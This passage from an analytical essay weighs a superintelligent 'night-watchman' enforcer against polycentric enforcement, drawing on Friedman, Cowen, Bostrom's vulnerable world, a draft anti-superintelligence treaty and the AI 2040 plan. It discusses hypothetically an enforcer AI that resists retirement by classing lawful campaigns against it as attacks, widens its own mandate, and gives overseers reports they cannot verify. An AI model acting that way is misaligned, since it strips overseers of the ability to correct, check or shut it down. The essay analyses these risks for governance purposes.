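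To prevent this, Bostrom would have the singleton tax the more ruthless ways of living, subsidise the ones worth preserving, and perhaps ban the most dangerous kinds of mind. He has a serious reason for each measure, and none of these reasons depends on the enforcer wanting power. But a body that uses taxes to decide which kinds of mind will flourish is doing more than enforcing minimal ground rules.

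An enforcer that has to protect itself may need to grow even if its mandate never changes. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any AI will seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this argument applies to systems competing with rivals of similar strength, which the AI Nanny would not have. But the Nanny would lack rivals only because it kept them from arising. As other AI systems improve, a night watchman has to improve as well or hold them back, and the LessWrong author would let it earn money in the world economy to pay for this. Nozick did not allow a protective agency to limit other people's strength merely because they might later misuse it, but both night-watchman proposals depend on doing so.

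Self-protection also involves the night watchman in politics, because it has to stop a plot to disable it but allow a lawful campaign to retire it. Such a campaign might organise strikes at the factories that supply the watchman, or fund research into its weaknesses so that voters can judge whether it is safe. An AI that cared only about keeping the peace could sincerely classify both as attacks.

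Even if no threat appeared, people might keep giving the enforcer more to do because it did its job so well. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, examines a superintelligence that has a limited domain, must be regularly reauthorised, and is subject to human powers to suspend or dissolve it. The paper assumes that the AI is at least trying to fulfil its mandate. Under a common principle of government, a higher authority should take on only what lower ones cannot do effectively. If the AI is better than any human institution at everything, that principle no longer limits it much, and Rost calls the resulting pressure to widen its mandate "structural and unrelenting". For example, an AI that tracks viruses to prevent attacks would also predict natural epidemics, and few people would want it to do nothing about them. Against this pressure,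 Rost argues that self-government has value even when someone else would govern better. To preserve that value, communities would have to keep choosing worse results, sometimes even when more people would die as a result.

Rost also doubts that human overseers could tell when the AI had gone too far. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. Because these checks work independently, one can make up for the failure of another. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, the checks would all fail together, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the AI's performance for themselves. His argument is conceptual and probably too pessimistic about the simplest ground rule, since anyone can see whether an army has crossed a border. It is more convincing about secret weapons. If the night watchman closes a laboratory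 and reports that the scientists were a few days from building a plague, the overseers may have no independent way to check the report.

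## The polycentric view of enforcement without a dominant power

Rost's overseers have to rely on the night watchman's account of the laboratory because the watchman is the only enforcer. People who favour a polycentric order, with several centres of power and none supreme, agree that somebody must be able to stop a violator. But they reject step 2, the claim that this requires an enforcer stronger than any community.

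Suppose the strongest island would gain 100 by seizing its neighbour, and no other island could beat it in a war. Ten of them could each impose a loss of 15 on it by closing their ports to its ships, refusing its money and arming the neighbour. It would then lose 150 by invading, so it has no reason to invade. The ban on conquest holds without a dominant power, provided the ten islands would respond to an invasion in this way.

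People already enforce many rules this way. In a debate on private governance in Cato Unbound, the economist Edward Stringham describes how stockbrokers in seventeenth-century Amsterdam traded options and forward contracts even though the government would enforce only the simplest share contracts. Brokers could do this because anyone who defaulted lost the business of everybody who heard about it. In *Anarchy and Efficient Law*, the economist David Friedman (1996) gives a rural example from Robert Ellickson's study of Shasta County, California. If a rancher keeps letting his cattle stray, his neighbours first spread the word about him. If that fails, they may drive the animals far away so that he has to fetch them, but a good neighbour doesn't go to court.

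The brokers and ranchers expected to deal with one another for years, and none of them could have taken over the market or the county by force. Whether such an order could survive among armed groups is a harder question.

### Agencies that would rather arbitrate than fight

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973, David Friedman (1995) imagines a society in which people buy protection from competing firms. A camera films a man named Joe carrying off a customer's television. The customer's agency tells Joe it will send men to collect it, and Joe replies that his own agency has promised to defend him. A fight would be expensive for both firms. They might have to pay their men more for the risk and raise their prices, and a third firm would take their customers. So they go to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator finds Joe guilty, his agency stands aside. If not, the other agency pays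 compensation. Friedman expects established firms to choose their arbitrators, and therefore the law that will apply, in advance.

Agencies whose customers want different laws can bargain. In Friedman's example, the customers of one agency would pay $20,000 a year for a court that uses the death penalty, and the customers of another would pay $40,000 for a court that doesn't. The second agency pays the first $30,000 to accept its court, and both are better off. Communities could settle the rules for their dealings with each other in much the same way. But in *Anarchy and Efficient Law* Friedman concedes that the bargaining starts from what each side could threaten if they fail to agree, so a strong agency may get better terms than a weak one. He expects these threats to matter less over time, much as borders don't move whenever one country grows richer than its neighbour.

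Friedman takes seriously the danger that the agencies will combine and set themselves up as a government. If there were only two or three in the United States, he thinks a conspiracy might be practical. If there were 10,000, the customers of any group that tried it would hire somebody else to protect them. He guesses that the number would be nearer 10,000, because police forces that serve a million people seem far too large to be efficient. Nozick, by contrast, expects one agency or federation to prevail in each territory.

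### Whether a network of agencies becomes a state

In *Law as a Public Good*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1992) argued that the cooperation Friedman relies on would also let the agencies collude. Most firms can ignore their competitors, but a protection agency is of little use if the other agencies ignore its decisions. The agencies therefore need a network of agreements and some way to deal with an outlaw agency that rejects arbitration, either by cutting it off or by fighting it. Cowen wrote that "if punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly," so agencies that can punish outlaws could also punish a newcomer, or a member that charged less than the rest had agreed.

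Ordinary cartels tend to break down because members cheat and new firms offer lower prices. Here, cheats and newcomers could not attract customers, because nobody in the network would arbitrate with them. The members could then divide up the territory and levy taxes.

Cowen answered Friedman's point about numbers in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*. He argued that the number that matters is how many bodies can make a final ruling, since even thousands of police forces can work together under a few such bodies. Agencies too numerous to collude would also be too numerous to punish outlaws. He also doubted Friedman's claim that businessmen would be less inclined to seize power than soldiers and politicians. The owners of a private network could keep the profits of a coup, which might make a coup more likely.

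Bryan Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, replied that punishing an outlaw differs from punishing a competitor. You avoid a thief because he may rob you. If you refuse to deal with a firm because it charges too little, you give up a good bargain for the benefit of its competitors. Caplan calls the first a self-interested boycott and the second an altruistic one. A network whose members join only self-interested boycotts can punish thieves but can't keep prices up.

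*Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham, 2003) distinguishes self-enforcing from non-self-enforcing cooperation. Suppose two agencies each earn 10 if they use the same court and nothing if they use different ones. Once they have agreed on a court, neither gains by switching. Now suppose they agree to charge high prices, which also earns them 10 each. An agency that secretly undercuts its rival gets 15 and leaves the rival with 2, and if both cut prices, each gets 5. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so the agreement lasts only if somebody punishes cheats.

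In his earlier critique, Caplan also argues that networks differ in strength. Visa runs a computer system that no member bank could afford alone, so expulsion would badly hurt a bank's card business. A professional association mostly arranges meetings, and many members could leave without much loss. Caplan thinks protection agencies would be more like the association. Most crime is local, so an agency in Los Angeles might deal regularly with twenty others nearby and almost never with one in Boston. Much of its income would come from patrols and guards, which need no network.

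Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that fixing prices takes more organisation than arbitration, but they deny that arbitration is as simple as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. When two agencies clash, each most wants the other to back down but would rather back down itself than fight. This gives two stable outcomes, one favouring each agency. An arbitrator can help only if both sides keep obeying the rulings, which requires the agencies to decide who belongs to the network, who may arbitrate and when to expel a member.

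Agencies this well organised could vote never to arbitrate with newcomers. A member would have less reason to break this agreement than a member of a price cartel would, because an agency that gives in to a newcomer may lose its customers to one that does not. Cowen and Sutter add that two-thirds of the members could threaten to expel the rest unless those agencies changed their laws, for example by banning drugs they had allowed.

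This last possibility should worry anyone who wants many different communities to live side by side. A league of islands formed only to prevent war could make a member give up its religion by threatening to expel it. That would be mandate creep, even though the league never created a separate enforcer.

One of their examples is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges set up in the early twentieth century to make football less violent. This required rules and a way to identify colleges that broke them. In 1952 the association used the same system to punish colleges that paid their players. A rival association failed to break the cartel, and in this case it took a government to curb the network. Federal antitrust lawsuits later weakened the restriction, and colleges have been able to pay athletes directly since 2025.

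*Law as a Regulated Private Good* (Hanson, 2000) proposes that private firms make and enforce law, while a central government, present from the start, only prevents them from colluding and defends the country. Hanson thinks the government might keep to those tasks if the public regarded them as its only legitimate ones. That may be so, but the proposal brings back a dominant enforcer, which polycentrists hoped to do without, even if its mandate is narrow.

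### Which ground rules enforce themselves

Caplan and Stringham's model fits rules that each community wants to follow as long as the others do, such as rules about which court hears a trade dispute, which travel documents are valid and how a ship signals that it comes in peace. It also fits a rule against dealing with communities that break their contracts, since anyone who deals with them is likely to be the next victim.

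Free exit is much closer to Cowen's model. Suppose a strict island locks up a woman who wants to leave. The other islands can go on trading with her captors at no risk to themselves, and would gain little by freeing her. Competition between communities doesn't help her either, because her own community is the dominant power within its borders. Aaron Ross Powell similarly argues in the Cato Unbound debate that a private community with compulsory fees, a single security firm and rules that bind residents who disagree looks a lot like a state. To help the woman, the other islands would have to keep up an altruistic boycott, and a network strong enough to organise one might also be strong enough to dictate to its members.

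The ban on conquest falls between these cases. Islands near an aggressor may help its victim because they expect to be next. Distant islands have less reason to help, unless they think the aggressor will eventually reach them.

Rules on pollution are weaker still, as Friedman recognises in *Anarchy and Efficient Law*. Suppose a filter on one island's power station costs 5 and is worth 1 to each of a hundred islands. If only two islands negotiate over it, they count a benefit of 2 and don't build it, although it would be worth 100 to all the islands together. A larger group could do better, but Friedman doubts that a hundred agencies would reach the best rule for all their customers by bargaining.

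### Ostrom's overlapping authorities

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom's version of polycentric order keeps governments and their power to coerce. In a 1961 article, he, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren opposed reformers who wanted to merge the many separate cities, counties and special districts that govern American metropolitan areas. The three argued that different services work best on different scales, and that separate governments can cooperate, compete and take their disputes to court. Some small cities near Los Angeles, for instance, bought their policing from the county.

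His wife and colleague, Elinor Ostrom, later studied police departments in several American cities. Her teams found that small and medium-sized departments usually served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, although large organisations were better placed to run crime laboratories. This is evidence against the assumption that one area needs one police force.

Vincent Ostrom called government a Faustian bargain. To get peace and justice, people give some individuals the power to harm others. He thought no society could avoid this bargain, but that people could choose its terms. If several authorities have limited and overlapping powers, a citizen mistreated by one can turn to another, and officials who enforce the law must themselves obey laws that others enforce. This resembles Madison's plan, which Ostrom admired and wrote a book about. Ostrom put more weight than Madison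 did on citizens' ability to set up new authorities for particular problems, and he rejected the idea that every society needs one final authority.

An archipelago could follow his advice by having one body inspect weapons, another run the embassies, and regional leagues supply the ships. If a weapons inspector abused an islander, the islander could complain to the embassy, and the leagues could refuse to support either body. This seems safer than UniGov. But the cities in Ostrom's evidence never had to worry that their neighbours would invade, because their national government would have stopped them. Their success is therefore little evidence that overlapping authorities could keep the peace with nobody above them.

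### Polycentric plans for advanced AI

In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson apply this way of thinking to AI and other powerful technologies. They see civilisation as a network of people with different goals who cooperate because each of them gains from it. They want AI systems to join that network without any one system gaining control of it. Against dangerous weapons, they favour mutual inspection and defences shared by many parties over monitoring by a single party.

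Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes the approach in the Future of Life Institute's *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*. Many parties would agree on which AI capabilities are too dangerous to develop and enforce the agreement together through what she calls a cryptographic monitoring fabric. Cryptography can let someone prove one fact without revealing others, so a company might, for example, prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without publishing its model.

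She also thinks AI could make voluntary agreements much easier. Each person might have an AI agent that searches for useful deals, negotiates terms and helps enforce them. That could ease the coordination problem in Weingast's model, because a hundred communities could quickly agree on what counts as a violation and what each will do about it. This would raise *r*, the strength of the coalition that would resist an enforcer. But the same agents could help the strongest communities collude, so Cowen's objection applies here too.

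Duettmann compares secure institutions to secure software. She cites seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose developers proved mathematically that it meets its specification. A system built around it can give each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who takes over one component doesn't automatically get the rest. An inspector could work under a similar limit, with access to a laboratory's pathogens but not to its staff's letters. When the interviewer asks whether modern AI systems can be built from separate components like this, she says she isn't technical in machine learning and doesn't know.

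Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that people should speed up technologies that help them protect themselves without a central protector. He calls this programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for "acceleration" and "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralised" or "democratic". His examples include air filtering, early detection of epidemics, secure software, and tools that help readers judge what is true. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade, as a place that has had both easy defence and local self-government.

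With strong enough defences, the ban on conquest would not need a dominant enforcer. Buterin's 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, keeps this defensive programme but adds legal liability and, as a last resort, a temporary worldwide pause on AI hardware. He evidently doubts that better defences will always arrive in time.

### Conquest and catastrophe

A ban on conquest can survive some violations. Suppose one island has a strength of 40 and twelve others have 10 each, and each island the strong one conquers adds 5 to its strength. After three conquests, it has 55 and the nine free islands have 90 between them, so they can still win if they unite. After six, it has 70 and they have only 60. The free islands therefore don't need to prevent the first attack or maintain a dominant fleet, but they must act before the sixth island falls, and better defences give them more time to do so.

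Friedman saw that nuclear weapons undermine this view. In the chapter of *The Machinery of Freedom* that he calls "the hard problem", an invader threatens to destroy any community that resists. After one or two demonstrations, the rest are eager to pay. Defence against such an invader has to cover a large area, and an anti-missile system can't protect only the people who paid for it. Friedman looks for voluntary ways to fund it, from charity to local organisations that would start by buying tax exemptions from the state. If none worked, he would keep the state for this one purpose, because if he must pay taxes, he "would rather pay them to Washington than to Moscow".

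An irreversible catastrophe is an even harder problem for the polycentric view. Having many independent communities helps against a conqueror, because more of them can join the resistance, but it is a disadvantage when a single failure anywhere can kill everyone and leave nobody to boycott the offender. If each community has a 0.1% chance per decade of releasing a weapon that destroys the world, two hundred communities together carry a risk of about 18% per decade, and two thousand carry a risk of about 86%.

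Polycentrists can try to make the catastrophe survivable. An engineered plague that would kill most people today might cause only a local outbreak if buildings filtered their air and laboratories could produce a vaccine within days. Others could then respond after the attack began, as they can to an invasion. This is probably the best use of Buterin's programme, but it depends on finding a defence for every such weapon. Duettmann herself says nobody knows how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence in the short run.

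They can also have communities inspect one another in advance. Suppose five inspectors from different islands visit each laboratory, and each has a one-in-five chance of missing a hidden weapon. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 times, which is better than a single inspector who misses one in a hundred. Five inspectors are also harder to bribe than one, and they can expose one another's lies. But they raise more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a weapon 2% of the time, at least one will do so in nearly 10% of inspections, so the islands will have to decide how many reports justify closing a laboratory.

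Mutual inspection works only if everyone submits to it. Private firms sometimes prevent harm in advance, as PayPal did when fraudsters were stealing over $10 million a month from it. Stringham recounts in Cato Unbound that the company built software that flagged suspicious accounts and let it suspend them. PayPal could do this because it controlled every account on its own system. But if a heavily armed island turns the inspectors away, the others must either accept the risk or force their way in. To do that reliably, their league must be stronger than any member, which makes the league itself a dominant power.

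Caplan's reasons for expecting weak networks also fail here. Unlike a burglary in Los Angeles, which hardly matters to people in Boston, a laboratory that could end the world matters to everybody. Every community would need to deal with every other, and expulsion from the inspection league might mean war. Cowen expects this kind of strong network to become a state.

The polycentrist can still answer that a league differs from UniGov because its members keep their own forces and can break it up. If one island's inspectors start collecting information on dissidents, the other islands can withdraw their support, whereas nobody could stop UniGov from doing the same. For weapons that can destroy everyone, the polycentric view therefore gives more reason to doubt step 3 than step 2. The polycentrist also has to accept that a league whose members can leave may fall apart when it is most needed.

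### Punishment that arrives too late

Distance rules out most of these options. The delays that lead Forethought to want a nightwatchman on every probe would also make any punishment by other colonies come too late. Colonies in neighbouring galaxies would each prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the burden of punishment to others.

A large enough defensive advantage may be enough to uphold the ban on conquest, since each star system could defend itself. But local defences would not prevent the spreading disasters and large-scale suffering that Forethought fears, or stop colonists from wasting enormous resources in a race to claim new stars. Even if each colony were very unlikely to do any of this, Forethought considers it a statistical certainty that some would, given billions of galaxies.

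Long delays would also weaken agreements. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some of their resources for something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. Reputation and the threat of retaliation deter cheating only if people care about what happens later. Someone who discounts the future by 0.001% a year would give a penalty two million years away about two billionths of its full weight.

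A polycentrist could try to act before the ships leave, while every launch site is still within reach of several rival inspectors, instead of sending a nightwatchman with every ship. The inspectors could check each ship's cargo, its software and perhaps its charter, but not what the colonists' descendants decided to build a thousand years after landing.

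## How much power the shortest workable list of rules needs

How strong an enforcer has to be depends on what it must stop and how often it can fail without disaster. A ban on conquest can still work after a few violations, but a ban on world-destroying weapons has to hold every time. Two people who agree on every ground rule may therefore want very different enforcers, depending on whether they are thinking of armies or of weapons made in laboratories.

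### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than through especially careful or wise technology policy.

Bostrom's main example is a variation on nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to suppress the physics, but scientists in other countries would rediscover it. Governments could also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Even in the version he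 calls optimistic, police raid private homes, pay informants and perhaps execute people on the spot for owning banned materials.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, and they have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

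He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first survives.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation.
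- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause a disaster by accident after concluding that the benefits outweigh the costs.

These dangers call for very different enforcers. To prevent a first strike, an enforcer has to watch only the few powers that could launch one, and better weapons design may also help. Strategists widely believe that missile submarines made the Cold War more stable, because neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's submarines in an opening attack. To prevent slow, cumulative damage, an enforcer has to regulate ordinary activities, as UniGov does with carbon emissions, but it can miss many small violations and still succeed. Policing does little against hidden risks, since nobody is trying to break a rule. The enforcer would have to delay experiments that everyone else considers worthwhile.

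Weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make are the hardest case for a settlement with minimal ground rules. Guarding the borders between communities wouldn't be enough, because anyone could have such a weapon at home. The enforcer would have to look inside every community, where people are supposed to be left alone under the settlement.

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, making people's motives less varied, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise. Stopping invention everywhere, for instance, is hardly realistic and would be so harmful that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in itself. That leaves policing, which has to stop crimes before anyone commits them, and global governance, which has to settle conflicts between states.

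To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag". Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, describes it as a necklace-like device with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag sends its data to "freedom centers", where AI looks for signs of trouble. A 2019 press article, *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, reports his estimate that equipping everyone at $140 a tag would cost less than 1% of world output. If that is roughly right, a government that wanted such a system could afford it.

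Bostrom's paper argues that a general ability to stabilise the world against black balls would require mass surveillance. Readers often take the thought experiment for a recommendation, but Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as also saying that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

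He also points out that in some scenarios people would need the surveillance system before anyone invents the weapon, which is a harder problem for anyone who wants a minimal enforcer. The founders of a settlement would then have to build the system to guard against a danger that might never appear, and Coyne's worry about the tools of protection would apply from the first day.

### How many attempts an enforcer can miss

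The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose there are eight billion people, and each year one in 100 million tries to release a plague that would devastate civilisation. That makes 80 attempts a year. To keep the expected number of successes to one a century, the enforcer can let through no more than one attempt in 8,000.

Suppose making the plague takes a large team and rare equipment, so that someone tries only once a decade. The enforcer can then meet the same target by stopping nine attempts in ten. Good police and intelligence services might manage that, whereas stopping all but one in 8,000 attempts worldwide would probably take something like the freedom tag.

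The stricter target would also require a great deal of force against innocent people. If the system wrongly flags one person in 10,000 each year, it will flag 800,000 innocent people along with at most 80 real plotters. The enforcer would have to search or detain them quickly, before it knew who the plotters were. This might not break Nozick's rule that guilt must be established before punishment, since detention need not count as punishment.

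It may be easier to reduce the number of attempts than to catch more of them. If only a million people could get the equipment, and they were no more dangerous than anyone else, there would be 0.01 attempts a year, and the enforcer would meet its target without catching anybody. Bostrom suggests several such measures against biological weapons, including background checks for laboratory staff, licences for amateurs, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine. People who wanted to cause a plague would try to get jobs in those laboratories, so the true rate would be higher, but the enforcer would have to watch only a million people instead of eight billion.

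How often enforcement can acceptably fail also depends on how much damage each missed attack does. Bostrom compares two projects, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and the other produces a deadly germ. Most cities would probably survive even if the police missed some of the nuclear teams, but one missed germ team could kill billions with a single release.

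### The duties in the two night-watchman proposals

Both proposals for a night-watchman AI, the treaty-based one in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* and Forethought's version for every space probe, give the machine more work than its name suggests. Some of the duties follow fairly directly from keeping the peace:

- stopping conquest and mass destruction;
- watching for preparations, including the construction of secret weapons;
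- preventing rival superintelligences, or checking that they will not interfere;
- protecting itself against anyone who tries to disable or alter it without authority;
- in Forethought's version, stopping any ship from leaving for another star without a nightwatchman on board.

The other duties serve further aims:

- stopping countries from claiming large parts of space too early, or from wasting resources in a race to reach the stars;
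- preventing permanent lock-in of other kinds, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power;
- preventing extortion and other underhanded negotiating tactics;
- enforcing contracts between star systems, if the parties ask for it;
- perhaps collecting taxes for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens;
- preventing astronomical amounts of suffering.

One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that it quietly added duties beyond a night watchman's. The commenter argued that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because each side uses its leverage over the other. The commenter also thought the duty to block early claims to space was unnecessary. Spain and Portugal divided the world outside Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, but they often renegotiated it and other countries almost completely ignored it.

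The objection seems right about negotiation but weaker about space, because a night watchman that bans war may protect whoever claims an asteroid first. Other countries could ignore the Treaty of Tordesillas partly because they could send their own ships, and an enforcer that stopped those ships would have upheld the treaty. So even a short list needs some rule about unclaimed territory, though not necessarily the one the author proposes.

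Dropping the added duties would greatly reduce the enforcer's discretion but would reduce its capacity much less. An AI strong enough to stop a superpower from invading its neighbour is also strong enough to collect taxes. The main exception is the duty to prevent suffering, which would require the enforcer to examine what people's computers were computing. Forethought observes, when discussing trade between galaxies, that a computer running happy minds would probably look much the same from space as one running copies of a particular person. Suffering minds would presumably be just as hard to identify from outside. An enforcer that only had to prevent new weapons might manage with less detailed checks.

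Even the duties on the first list require a lot of monitoring. Forethought suggests matching the effort to the danger, so that a few people might evade taxes but nobody could evade the checks for a weapon that destroys the universe. That would help, but the strictest check still determines how much the machine must be able to monitor.

Another commenter would shorten the list further, so that a "Guardian AI" would prevent only self-replicating weapons, such as engineered germs, and other powerful AIs that could improve themselves. The commenter expects the task to become much harder once it includes general peacekeeping. Under this proposal, communities would have to deter ordinary invasions alone or with allies, as polycentrists already expect. The Guardian AI would have far fewer disputes to judge, but it would still need to watch laboratories and computers everywhere.

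### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Every version of the list bans rival superintelligences, so even the shortest one needs an enforcer that can apply that ban. Two groups have worked out in detail how governments could enforce it with treaties, inspectors and controls on computer chips before any night-watchman AI exists.

In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out:

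- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training. It also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the treaty.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must submit their code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight.

The top limit is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They want a margin because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

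To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s could stay outside the system, and would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

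Chips are convenient to control. Developers of the most advanced AI need thousands of them, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. An enforcer that could track them would have much less reason to monitor people.

But Scher and colleagues don't think chip controls are enough, because researchers find ways to get better results from the same chips. So the treaty also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

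The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could go on to disrupt their AI projects by other means. Countries outside the treaty would not be allowed to own large numbers of AI chips. The coalition would therefore need to be stronger than any country that refused to join, much as step 2 requires. The United States and China would also police each other, but neither would dominate the other, because each could veto the other's proposals and would keep its own forces and intelligence services. For these two powers the arrangement is close to the polycentric view, but smaller countries might see it as a single enforcer led jointly by the two.

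The draft treaty also allows its restrictions to expand. The head of its technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, chips or research if waiting posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it. The ban on research might also expand if an entirely different approach to AI began to look dangerous. Each provision has a sensible purpose, but together they would give the enforcer regular opportunities to widen its mandate.

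Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the plan's centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They suggest that shared control, narrow powers and openness would reduce this risk. They also argue that the present course is much riskier, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and would concentrate power this much. Someone who doubts either claim has less reason to accept the treaty's dangers.

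### Plan A and public research

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published another plan, *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A" and describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike the draft treaty, the plan lets AI research continue for most of that time.

Under the plan outlined in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the world stops training new models while the two powers negotiate. Training then resumes under joint regulation. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news digest, reports that auditors would track 98.5% of chips at monitored sites. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary, says countries would also trade permits for computing power under a cap,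 to keep economic growth to one doubling a year. That cap goes well beyond a rule against rival superintelligences, since it would control how fast the whole economy grows.

The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* differs from the draft treaty mainly in who gets to watch. It proposes that almost all AI research become public immediately, and it separates two kinds of data centre. Inference centres only run approved models for customers. Research centres can train new models, and American and Chinese auditors monitor everything there. Anyone can buy computing time in a research centre and study the newest models with the same access as a company's own researchers.

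The plan keeps the models' weights secret so that thieves can't copy the models. To make theft harder, it limits all data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. A ten-terabyte model would take nearly four months to leak at that rate, but a description of a new algorithm could leak in less than a second.

The plan also treats customers differently according to risk. Most people could use models without anyone keeping a record, as long as they were somewhat behind the most advanced models. People who used AI to build robots or chip-making equipment, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have their AI's work logged. Researchers who used AI to develop more AI would have to do so inside the research centres.

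Public research would be a check on the enforcer. If an official used the rules to punish a disfavoured company, outside experts could examine the same evidence. Publishing each step of training would also make it much harder to hide the secret loyalties that worry Davidson and colleagues. This partly answers Rost's concern about overseers who have to take the enforcer's word, at least while human experts can still understand the research.

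Full transparency, though, would leak about 67% of progress in algorithms to secret projects, by the plan's very rough estimate. The estimate falls to about 47% if researchers work inside a security boundary and publish only edited reports, and to about 14% if researchers and auditors stay inside the centres without outside contact. The plan still favours openness, on the view that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. It predicts that the leading companies and much of the American executive branch would oppose the idea.

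According to the interview summary, the authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. They evidently don't regard their enforcer as a guarantee.

### When watching data centres is no longer enough

Both plans depend on superintelligence needing a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose, for illustration, that someone could build a superintelligence today with 10^28 FLOP. At that rate, it would take less than 10^24 FLOP after about eight and a half years, so the treaty's ban might not cover the training run. After about twelve and a half years, it would take 10^22 FLOP, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could complete in a week.

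Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a treaty's limits obsolete before inspectors knew about it. Plan A would make this worse, because its openness would let any secret project learn of the discovery quickly. According to the digest, Plan A assumes that about ten years would pass before people could build computing power that nobody can track.

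The enforcer would then have to watch much more than data centres. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor these machines, and they think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that governments could also keep track of important AI researchers, monitor their computers, make AI models refuse to help with AI research, and slow or stop the production of advanced chips.

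Weapons would be another difficulty. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. A data centre stays in one place and draws a lot of electricity, but a drone's computer can move around, and an army has good reasons not to let a rival examine it.

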